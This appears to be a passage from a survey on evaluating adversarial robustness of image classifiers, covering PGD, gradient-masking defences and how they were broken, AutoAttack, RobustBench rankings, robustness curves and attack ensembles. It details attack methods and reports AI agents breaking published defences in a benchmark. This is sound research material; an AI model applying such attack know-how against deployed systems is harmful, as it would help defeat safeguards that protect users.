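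If a pixel value is 0.500, the budget is 0.031 and the step size is 0.010, a random start might put the value at 0.512. If raising it increases the loss, the next two steps take it to 0.522 and 0.532, and the projection cuts the last value back to 0.531. If the gradient then changes sign, the value drops to 0.521. The attack updates all the other pixel values in the same way at the same time. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself and shortens the total change to length ε if it exceeds that. If the label is still correct after a set number of steps, the attacker can try again from another random start.

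Mądry's team ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on a few images. The runs ended far apart but with nearly the same loss, which suggested that more searching would gain little. The team conjectured that a network resistant to PGD would resist every attack that relies only on gradients, though they couldn't rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. Their experiments covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

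The conjecture has held up well for their own CIFAR-10 network. A later version of PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 44.75%, and adding three other attacks lowered it only to 44.04%. However, the conjecture fails badly for networks with masked gradients.

### Defences that hid their gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine supposedly resisted attackers with full knowledge of the network, and none came with a certificate. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the team broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, within the budgets the defences' inventors had chosen.

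They found three causes of masking and a way around each. Some defences contained a step with no usable gradient, so the attack computes the gradient through a smooth substitute, as Weng's team later did for CLEVER. Other defences altered the image at random, so the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. The rest passed the image through a long loop of computations in which the gradient vanished or exploded. A change of variables lets the attacker avoid differentiating through the loop.

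Both ImageNet defences fell to 0% accuracy, and the four CIFAR-10 defences that relied on masking fell to between 0% and 9%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of these defences also used. The MNIST defence kept 55% accuracy. Mądry's adversarial training showed no masking and kept 47%.

The team also listed five signs of masking:

- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
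- Attacks without access to gradients work better than attacks with it.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The list of signs that a defence masks gradients came with a warning that it might not cover every case. Researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound, according to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022). Popovic's team found that defences that inject random noise can mask gradients without showing all the signs.

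The survey helped to establish adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for a specific defence after studying how it works. The strength of these attacks still depends on the evaluator's skill. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. In a single 2020 study, Florian Tramèr's team broke thirteen defences, many of which their inventors had tested with adaptive attacks.

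### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that needs no tuning for each new defence. They blamed many poor evaluations on PGD's fixed step size, its usual loss function and researchers' habit of relying on PGD alone.

PGD may never reach the edge of the budget if its steps are too small, as in the test of the Robustness Difference Index, and it jumps back and forth over the best points if they are too large. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts the step size itself, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised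 the loss, or if the previous check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

When logits are very large, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss can round to zero. This is the problem that stopped DeepFool on distilled networks. A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 was 81.3% accurate on unaltered images and 79.7% accurate under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but other attacks reduced its accuracy to about 40%. Dividing its logits by a constant, the check suggested above for VGG-16, made PGD much more effective.

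Croce and Hein's replacement is the difference of logits ratio,

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{f_y-\max_{k\ne y}f_k}{f_{(1)}-f_{(3)}},$$

where f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If "wolf" is correct with a logit of 10, "husky" has 8 and "coyote" has 5, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 5 gives −10/25, which is the same, so this loss passes the scaling test. It becomes positive only when the label is wrong.

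AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** makes one run of 100 steps towards any wrong label. Croce and Hein kept this loss because it works best on randomised defences.
2. **Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR** makes 100 steps towards each of the nine rivals with the highest logits. It still works when large logits defeat cross-entropy.
3. **FAB**, like DeepFool, linearises the boundary with a rival and looks for the smallest change that crosses it. It also tries nine rivals, with 100 steps each, and succeeds if the change fits within the budget.
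4. **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes random square patches, keeps the changes that help, and may query the network 5,000 times, so even a function as flat as Goodfellow's staircase gives it no zero gradients to get stuck on.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for five of the networks that Croce and Hein tested, at the usual ℓ∞ budget for each dataset.

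| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 94.1 | 93.6 | 94.7 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with large logits | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 with k-winners-take-all units | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
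| ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation than AutoAttack.

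The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 networks, the best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.8%. Automatic step sizes lowered this to 54.0%, and changing the loss to DLR lowered it to 48.5%. Every attack in the set also trailed the best attack on some network, by as much as 89 percentage points for cross-entropy Auto-PGD, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for the DLR attack.

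A certificate can show how close AutoAttack comes to the true robust accuracy. For one MNIST network trained to be easy to certify, AutoAttack gave 93.96% and a verifier proved at least 93.32%. RobustBench, the public ranking, lists a similar five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 32.64% under AutoAttack and 32.24% proven. AutoAttack therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points on these networks. Nobody has a proof nearly as tight for a large ImageNet network at 4/255, so the same check isn't possible there. The original ImageNet evidence was also limited to two ResNet-50s from the same source, tested on 1,000 photos.

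AutoAttack is still widely used. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Plain PGD remains a poor substitute on ImageNet. For eleven robust models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack. PGD also ranked a WideResNet-50-2 above a small XCiT transformer, while AutoAttack put the transformer slightly ahead.

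### RobustBench and its ImageNet leaders

According to Croce and colleagues, RobustBench applies AutoAttack only to networks that in general have non-zero gradients with respect to their input, give the same output each time for the same image, and don't run an optimisation loop to classify it. They argue that defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, unless they come with a proof, as randomised smoothing does. The rules therefore exclude most of the masking methods that Athalye's team found.

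The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, where the test uses 5,000 validation images. The ranking has a column that marks AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the site then lists the lowest accuracy found as the "best known" figure.

The next table gives leading and older ImageNet networks from the ranking's software package as of May 2026.

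| Network | Type | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, trained with the MIMIR method | transformer | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Swin-L, from a 2023 comparison | transformer | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| ConvNeXt-B with a modified first stage | convolutional | 75.90% | 56.14% |
| RaWideResNet-101-2 | convolutional | 73.44% | 48.94% |
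| ResNet-50, best of three | convolutional | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 52.92% | 25.32% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | convolutional | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The best transformer leads the best purely convolutional network by 1.2 points, while convolutional networks differ from one another by up to 33. Whether a network is convolutional seems to matter less than its size, design and training. A system that combines the two types, ConvNeXtV2-L with Swin-L, scores 58.50% and is the most accurate on unaltered photos, at 81.48%.

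The ranking is an incomplete record of progress. Its newest ImageNet entry dates from September 2024, and it omits the strongest result of that year. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a billion-weight model trained on a billion images, more than 11 percentage points above the listed leader.

### When the standard attacks miss

MeanSparse is a small addition made to a network after adversarial training. It removes small deviations of each internal feature from its average, on the theory that these deviations contribute little to accuracy but carry much of an adversarial change. The network then stops responding to small changes in those features near their averages, which probably deprives gradient attacks of information.

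On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the MeanSparse network at 44.78% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.67% for the network it modifies. An adapted attack, which ignores the added step when computing the gradient, reduced its accuracy to 42.25%. The best known figure for the original network is 42.66%, so the apparent gain of two points became a loss of 0.4 points. RobustBench had not flagged the MeanSparse result as unreliable.

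On CIFAR-10 too, the MeanSparse network that Bunzel lists as most robust, at 75.28%, falls to 73.10% under the adapted attack, below the 73.71% of the network it modifies. On ImageNet, the MeanSparse versions of Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are now at 58.92% and 58.22%, also slightly below the originals.

Other overestimates were larger, but they were flagged in the warning column. A CIFAR-10 network with an added block based on differential equations had 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples made on the network without the block lowered that to 64.20%, below the unmodified network's 66.56%. The k-winners-take-all network fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack and another run of Auto-PGD. Square Attack had already lowered this network's accuracy much more than any gradient attack had, which is a classic sign of gradient masking.

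These errors are small compared with the drops of 30 points or more that AutoAttack revealed in 2020. They still matter near the top of a ranking, where a gain of one or two points can look like a new record.

### A thousand classes and 5,000 photos

AutoAttack's nine targets cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 999 on ImageNet. The original version of FAB considered every other class at each step, but Croce and Hein found that this took too much computation on the two larger datasets. AutoAttack therefore has the same problem with low-scoring classes as DeepFool, although cross-entropy Auto-PGD and Square Attack can still reach any label.

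This shortcut seems to weaken the attack only slightly so far. On the adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50, targeting nine incorrect classes in turn reduced accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 32.0% for five untargeted runs with the same loss function. On CIFAR-100, an attack called MALT, which chooses its targets differently, lowered two of the top scores by only 0.01 and 0.06 points. This is only indirect evidence about ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes.

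AutoAttack uses 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further passes through the network on a photo that survives every attack. For ConvNeXt-L, 2,924 of the 5,000 photos survive, and these take about 5.6 million gradient steps and 14.6 million further passes. By comparison, CLEVER uses 512,000 gradients for one photo and one rival class. Targeting all 999 rival classes would multiply AutoAttack's gradient steps by about 105. Fragile networks take much less computation to test, because each attack runs only on the photos that survived the earlier ones.

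Using 5,000 photos instead of all 50,000 saves computation but adds sampling error. If the true robust accuracy is p and the sample has n photos, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is 1.4 points either way for a p of 50% and 5,000 photos, and 3.1 points for 1,000. The two leading Swin-L networks differ by 0.12 points, or six photos, so their order means nothing.

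Comparing two networks on the same photos is more precise than these margins suggest, because an unusually easy sample raises both scores. The eleven robust models mentioned above all scored 0.5 to 2.0 points higher on that study's 1,000 photos than on RobustBench's 5,000. The smaller sample was probably a little easier, but the ranking barely changed. Comparing scores from different samples is less reliable. For example, ConvNeXt-L scored 60.1% on the smaller sample, which would put it above every network in the RobustBench table.

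The standard ResNet-50 got none of the 5,000 photos right under attack, which implies a true robust accuracy below about 0.06%. AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 would probably also score close to zero at 4/255, although Su and colleagues measured clear differences in how much an image must change before each network misclassifies it. Because of this floor effect, the usual metric can't rank standard networks, even with a larger sample. A much smaller budget would separate some of them, but the ranking could depend on the budget chosen, a problem that budget-free rankings try to avoid.

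### A common test or a tailored one

The best argument for a fixed set of attacks is that every network faces the same test. RobustBench points out that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and, by definition, can't be standardised. If a team spends a month attacking a rival's network and an afternoon attacking its own, the two accuracies aren't comparable. AutoAttack also removes the temptation to stop tuning an attack once the defence looks good.

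However, a defence's developers can run AutoAttack as often as they like and keep the version that scores best, even if the improvement comes from disrupting the attacks rather than from greater robustness. The eligibility rules limit this but don't prevent it, as MeanSparse shows. They also mean that the ranking doesn't cover randomised defences or those that clean up the image with an optimisation loop. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

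AI agents may make adaptive attacks much less work. Carlini and colleagues gave agents the papers and code of 75 defences for image classifiers and asked them to produce adversarial examples. Of the defences, 24 came from a self-study course that presents published defences in simple, readable code. The other 51 were real research code. The team selected 211 papers with code but could get the defences from only 46 of them to run.

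In the benchmark's first version, from March 2025, the best agent on the real defences broke 21% of them. For the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A success doesn't always discredit the original defence, because the benchmark may use a simplified or poorly tuned version of it. Agents have improved greatly since 2025, so the 37% probably understates what they can do now.

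If adaptive attacks took few resources, saving resources would be a weaker reason to use a fixed set of attacks. A fixed set would still make networks easier to compare, since an agent might find an effective attack against one network and overlook an equally good one against another. A ranking could reduce this problem by giving the agent the same amount of compute for every entry and publishing its result next to the AutoAttack score.

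## Robustness curves and attack ensembles

A ranking of models at one perturbation budget can reverse at another. Suppose that two models classify the same five images correctly, and that their nearest errors lie at these ℓ∞ distances, in units of 1/255:

| | Five distances | Mean | Median | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0% |
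| Model B | 1, 1, 9, 9, 9 | 5.8 | 9 | 60% | 60% |

At a budget of 4/255, an attacker fools model B on two images and model A on none. At 8/255, the attacker fools A on all five images but B still on only two. B looks better by both mean and median, but neither shows that two of B's errors are very close to the original images.

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. A's curve stays at 100% up to 5/255 and then drops straight to zero. B's curve drops to 60% at 1/255, stays level until 9/255 and then drops to zero. The curves cross at 5/255, so A is more robust at budgets from 1/255 to 5/255, and B is more robust from 5/255 to 9/255.

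Each of the n images holds the curve up by 1/n until the budget reaches that image's distance dᵢ. The area under the curve is therefore the mean distance:

$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_i .$$

Here ρ(ε) is the robust accuracy at budget ε, and an image the model misclassifies without any perturbation has distance zero. Any score based on the whole area under the curve is an average distance in another form.

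### Crossings between real models

Bastani and colleagues plotted adversarial frequency against ε, an early form of the robustness curve. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert (2019) proposed using such curves instead of reporting robustness at a single budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending the plot until accuracy reaches zero, because a curve that levels off above zero means the attack is failing.

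Few researchers drew full curves at first. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, counted 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences. Twelve reported results at only one budget, and five examined the whole range. The team then tested five small CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

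| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Training on a provable bound | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Adversarial training with a margin penalty | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Margin penalties for several norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Among the four robust networks, the adversarially trained one ranks first at a perturbation budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. The attack was plain PGD, so a stronger one would lower some of the measured accuracies, but researchers used all three budgets for CIFAR-10 at the time and could have picked any of them.

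Reporting two or three budgets doesn't remove the problem in principle. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of budgets that share no values, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second is more robust at every budget on the other. Their construction uses points on a number line, so it doesn't show how often the robustness curves of real image classifiers cross.

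The robustness curves of well-known defences do cross. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) drew curves for 16 defence models. On CIFAR-10, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, kept more accuracy than the ordinary version at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and less at 0.15 (about 38/255). Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) extended the method to 55 ImageNet models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. They also found that two earlier benchmarks had given conflicting results on whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks because the benchmarks used different budgets.

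A curve can also show that a model is robust only up to the budget it was trained for. Risse's team tested an MNIST network trained with a budget of 0.1 and found that its curve bends near that value. They took the bend as a possible sign that training had moved the errors only just past the budget.

### Tracing the curve in one run

PGD searches within a fixed budget, so drawing a curve with it takes a separate run for each budget or a binary search for each image. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error and returns one distance per image, and sorting these distances gives the whole curve.

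C&W and DeepFool are both minimum-norm attacks, but C&W needs many steps to tune its weight λ, and DeepFool often overestimates the distance. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, combined PGD's simple steps with a budget that changes during the run. Their attack, FMN, repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the margin and its gradient at the current image.
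2. If the attack hasn't found an error yet, set the budget to the current distance plus the margin divided by the size of the gradient, which is DeepFool's estimate of the remaining distance.
3. If it has found one, shrink the budget by a small percentage when the current image is misclassified, and enlarge it by that percentage when it isn't.
4. Take a step that lowers the margin, then bring the image back within the budget and the legal range of pixel values.

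With a margin of 1.2 and a gradient of length 4, the first budget is 1.2/4 = 0.3. If the attack later finds an error at 0.40 and the current reduction is 5%, it next tries 0.38. The percentage reduction and the step size shrink during the run, so the image settles close to the decision boundary. The attack returns the smallest successful change it found.

Every distance found this way is an upper bound, so the measured curve never lies below the true one. Two measured curves may cross because the attack worked less well on one of the models.

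### An index for attacks

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, measured how much attacks differ. They compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks and gave each one 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For every image they recorded the smallest distance that any of the attacks had found, and these smallest distances give the best known curve. The optimality index of an attack a on one model is

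$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_*}.$$

A_a is the area under the attack's curve, and A_* is the area under the best known curve. Both areas are measured from a budget of zero to ε₀, the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images. (The published formula has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ(0), but the text describes ρ(0), and ρ(ε₀) is close to zero.) An attack scores 100% if it matches the best known distance on every image and zero if it finds no adversarial examples within ε₀.

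An attack on model B from the example might find distances of 3, 3, 9, 9 and 9 instead of 1, 1, 9, 9 and 9. The areas are then 6.6 and 5.8, ε₀ is 9, and the index is (9 − 6.6) / (9 − 5.8), or 75%.

On five CIFAR-10 models, the best attack in each norm had an average index between 92.9% and 98.4%. On four ImageNet models, the best reached at least 98%. But only 35 implementations were tested on ImageNet, so the best known curve there may be further from the true curve, which would raise every score. DeepFool did badly. The version in a popular library scored 41% in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, hardly better than the one-step gradient method at 38%.

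Implementations of the same attack also differed widely, so a robustness figure can depend on which library the evaluator uses. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 91% in its inventors' code and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which used up the allowance of passes on five random starts instead of one. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the inventors' version scored 39% and another library's scored 97%. The main difference the team noted between those two was the default loss. The inventors' version used cross-entropy, and the other used the difference of logits ratio.

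None of the top attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all rescaled the gradient so that its length didn't determine the step size. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so each missed some nearby errors that others found.

### Adding confidence to the curve

A robustness curve records only whether an image is misclassified. In 2024, Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, proposed a score that also uses the model's confidence. For one image and one budget, they look for the change that lowers the probability p of the correct label the most, and compute

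$$c=\max\Big(0,\ 1+\frac{\log p}{\log m}\Big),$$

where m is the number of classes. The adversarial hypervolume is the average of c over ten evenly spaced budgets, up to 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 2.5 in ℓ2, and then over all the images.

All published hypervolume results are for CIFAR-10, and they often rank models differently than robust accuracy does. One WideResNet-28-10 had 72.4% accuracy at 8/255 and a hypervolume of 0.70, while a WideResNet-34-10 had 60.3% accuracy and a hypervolume of 0.75. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model with higher robust accuracy may simply be less confident.

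That explanation counts against the score as a measure of distance, because it means the score fails the logit-scaling test. For two classes and a margin of 2, p is 0.881 and c is 0.82. Multiplying the logits by 5 raises c to almost 1 without changing which inputs are misclassified. A misclassified image can also add to the total, because c is positive whenever p is above 1/m. With a thousand classes, an image whose correct label has a probability of 1% has a c of 0.33, so the score would probably be less informative on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

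### Dividing a query budget among attacks

Since every attack misses some errors, Scionis and colleagues combined several in July 2026. They call the best known curve for a model the attack frontier. Computing it requires running every attack in their pool with random restarts and nine target classes each, which takes roughly 60,000 queries (forward or backward passes) per image in ℓ∞. They wanted to come close to the frontier with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

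The greedy procedure starts with no attacks and considers every way of giving one attack more queries, in multiples of 100 and up to 1,000 per run. It picks the option that raises the average optimality index the most per extra query, and repeats until the queries run out. If 400 queries for one attack would raise the index by 4 points and 1,000 for another would raise it by 6, the first gains 0.010 points per query and the second 0.006, so it picks the first. The larger ensembles extend the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and add more later.

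The team used 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models, all trained to be robust, with 1,000 images for each model. They chose the query allocations on 17 models and tested them on the other 13, five of which were ImageNet models. Of the 12,000 queries available in ℓ∞, the procedure gave 7,500 to a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its own budget, 3,500 to the PDPGD attack and 1,000 to a single run of FMN.

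The next table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the held-out models. The middle columns give the number of models on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the usual budget | Average robust accuracy at the usual budget, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
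| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensembles clearly improve on AutoAttack in ℓ2. On one ImageNet model, they reduced robust accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack, and a lower accuracy means a stronger attack. In ℓ∞, the norm that most rankings use, the two methods are nearly equal. The average index over the curve was 99.57% for the ensembles and 99.23% for AutoAttack. Part of that gap may come from the method of comparison. AutoAttack returns no distances, so the team ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, which lie above the true curve wherever it is convex.

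An evaluator comparing models with an attack ensemble can sometimes stop early, because more queries can only lower a measured robustness curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is below an established model's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model without running the remaining 8,000. This is safe only if the established model's curve is accurate, because a stronger attack could still lower it.

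### Ranking models by area

For models, Scionis and colleagues turn the idea around. The defence frontier takes, for each image, the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a model f is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier. Both areas run up to the largest distance in the pool, so the identity from the five-image example applies:

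$$\text{DOI}(f)=\frac{\sum_i d_i(f)}{\sum_i \max_g d_i(g)} .$$

In the example, the frontier's distances are 5, 5, 9, 9 and 9, with a mean of 7.4. Model A scores 5 / 7.4, or 68%, and model B scores 5.8 / 7.4, or 78%.

The index divides each model's mean minimal distortion by the same constant, so it ranks models by that mean. Researchers had computed this kind of average since DeepFool, though with much weaker attacks. As the team says, the ranking requires no choice of budget, but it has the weaknesses of any mean.

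The team reran the AutoAttack ranking at ten budgets to show how much the choice of budget matters. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two. Yet the team reports seeing only one pair of ℓ∞ curves that cross beyond the usual budget.

The rank changes and the count of crossings can both be right because the rank changes cover the whole range of budgets, while the count covers only crossings beyond 4/255. When two neighbours in the ranking swap, each moves one place, so ten models can move two places each only if there are at least ten swaps. At least nine of those would have to happen at or below 4/255. Swaps are to be expected there because the ranking at a budget of zero is by accuracy on unaltered photos, and adversarial training often trades some of that accuracy for robustness.

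The team's results suggest more crossings between robustness curves beyond 4/255 than the one it reports. The table lists the six most robust ImageNet models under the paper's labels. Four of the six rank in the same order by both measures.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | DOI in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| I3 | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| I9 | 54.0% | 83.9% |
| I10 | 53.1% | 82.0% |
| I4 | 51.3% | 79.5% |
| I2 | 46.1% | 65.9% |
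| I1 | 45.3% | 74.1% |

I3 ranks first at the usual budget of 4/255 but fourth by area, and I1 and I2 swap places. A model that trails at 4/255 but has the larger area must lead at some other budget, so each of these four pairs of curves crosses. The crossings probably lie above 4/255. I3's curve stays at or above 54.1% up to 4/255, which sets a minimum for its area and therefore for the area that one index point represents. To gain all its extra area below 4/255, I4 would have to lead I3 there by more than three percentage points on average, even though it trails by 2.8 points at 4/255. The other three pairs would need average leads of five or six points.

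### Choices hidden in the indices

Both indices depend on the pool. Adding a very robust model lowers every other model's DOI but leaves their order unchanged. Adding a better attack lowers the optimality index of the existing attacks and can change their order.

A high optimality index doesn't prove that an attack is close to the true minimum. The pool contains only attacks that use gradients, so they can all fail on a model with gradient masking, and each would still score close to 100% relative to the others. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't evaluate such models faithfully.

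A single image can distort the optimality index. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images correctly, the best known distances average 5/255, and an attack's distances average 5.5/255, which is 10% too long. If no distance exceeds 15/255, the limit ε₀ is 15/255 and the index is (15 − 5.5) / (15 − 5), or 95%. If one image has a distance of 60/255, the averages hardly change, but the limit becomes 60/255 and the index rises to about 99%. With that limit, a score of 99.57% would mean distances about 5% too long, so differences between scores above 99% are hard to interpret.

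The DOI is less sensitive to a single image, because the limit cancels out of its formula. An image at 60/255 adds only 0.06/255 to the mean over 1,000 images. A small group of very robust images can still have a large effect. Moving the most robust 1% of images from 30/255 to 60/255 raises the mean by 0.3/255, as does moving 30% of the images from 7.5/255 to 8.5/255. Both would change the DOI equally, but on CIFAR-10 the second would add 30 points to the robust accuracy at the usual budget and the first would add nothing.

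Some large budgets may deserve no weight. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, Risse and colleagues found that the closest two from different classes were 0.27 apart in ℓ∞. Changing each by half that distance, about 34/255, can produce the same image, so no classifier can be right about both at that budget. Most pairs are further apart, but the example shows that robustness at large budgets isn't always possible or even desirable.

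An evaluator could measure the area under each curve only up to a maximum budget, as the adversarial hypervolume does, but the ranking can then depend on that maximum. In the five-image example, stopping at 6/255 gives an area of 5 for model A and 4 for model B, while stopping at 8/255 gives 5 for A and 5.2 for B. Ranking two models with crossing curves by a single number requires deciding which budgets matter.

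### Reasons to keep a fixed budget

When an application specifies how much an attacker can change, robust accuracy at that budget is the measure that matters, and the rest of the curve is less important. The statement that a model withstands every attack tried within 4/255 on 54% of photos can also be understood on its own, whereas a DOI of 75% means little without the list of other models in the pool.

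A fixed perturbation budget also lets the evaluator concentrate the search. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was slightly stronger than the ensembles, although it used an average of at most 6,691 queries per image on the held-out models, compared with 12,000 for the ensembles. Verifiers also usually work at one budget, so the results of attacks and proofs are easiest to compare at that budget.

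These advantages disappear for standard ImageNet networks, which all score about zero at 4/255. A budget-free ranking would help most for these networks, but Scionis and colleagues ranked only models trained for robustness.

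## The choice of perturbations and test images

Before computing a robustness metric, an evaluator must choose which perturbations to allow and which images to test. Most evaluators allow every perturbation up to a fixed size in one norm (an ℓp ball) and test a random sample of the standard test set. Changing either choice can move the same network's score from 0% to over 97%.

### Pixel distance and visible change

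Researchers use the ℓp ball to approximate the set of changes that leave a photo looking the same, but the approximation is poor for a 224 × 224 photo. Adding 0.05 to every pixel value only makes the photo slightly brighter, but the change is more than three times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. A change of 4/255 to every pixel value has an ℓ2 norm of 6.1, and so does a change of 0.5 to every value in a 7 × 7 square of pixels. People would barely notice the first change but easily see the second.

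Norms also ignore where in the picture a change falls. People notice changes more in smooth areas such as sky than in busy ones such as fur. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, collected 23 metrics, including one that accounts for this. The perturbation sensitivity distance of an adversarial image is

$$\text{PSD}=\sum_j\frac{|\delta_j|}{\sigma_j},$$

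where δ_j is the change to pixel j and σ_j is the standard deviation of the pixel values around it. If σ is 0.01 in the sky and 0.1 in the fur, the same change counts ten times as much in the sky. (In a perfectly uniform area σ is zero, so the formula needs a minimum value for it.)

The framework also includes structural similarity, the basis of PASS. Both scores measure how visible the perturbation is in an adversarial image that an attack has already produced. If the attack searched only inside an ℓp ball, the scores can't reveal errors outside it.

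### Attacks outside the ball

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that a network has not met in training. Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that alters a photo x, where δ holds the settings of the alteration instead of changes to individual pixels. PGD adjusts δ to cause an error while keeping its norm within a limit. The benchmark has eight core attacks:

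- **Wood** overlays a pattern of concentric rings.
- **Glitch** greys the photo, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar.
- **JPEG** alters the frequency values in which the JPEG format stores small blocks of the image.
- **Gabor** covers parts of the photo with a type of textured noise.
- **Kaleidoscope** overlays coloured polygons.
- **Pixel** averages the colours within square blocks.
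- **Elastic** warps the photo.
- **Snow** adds snowflakes and adjusts the intensity of each one.

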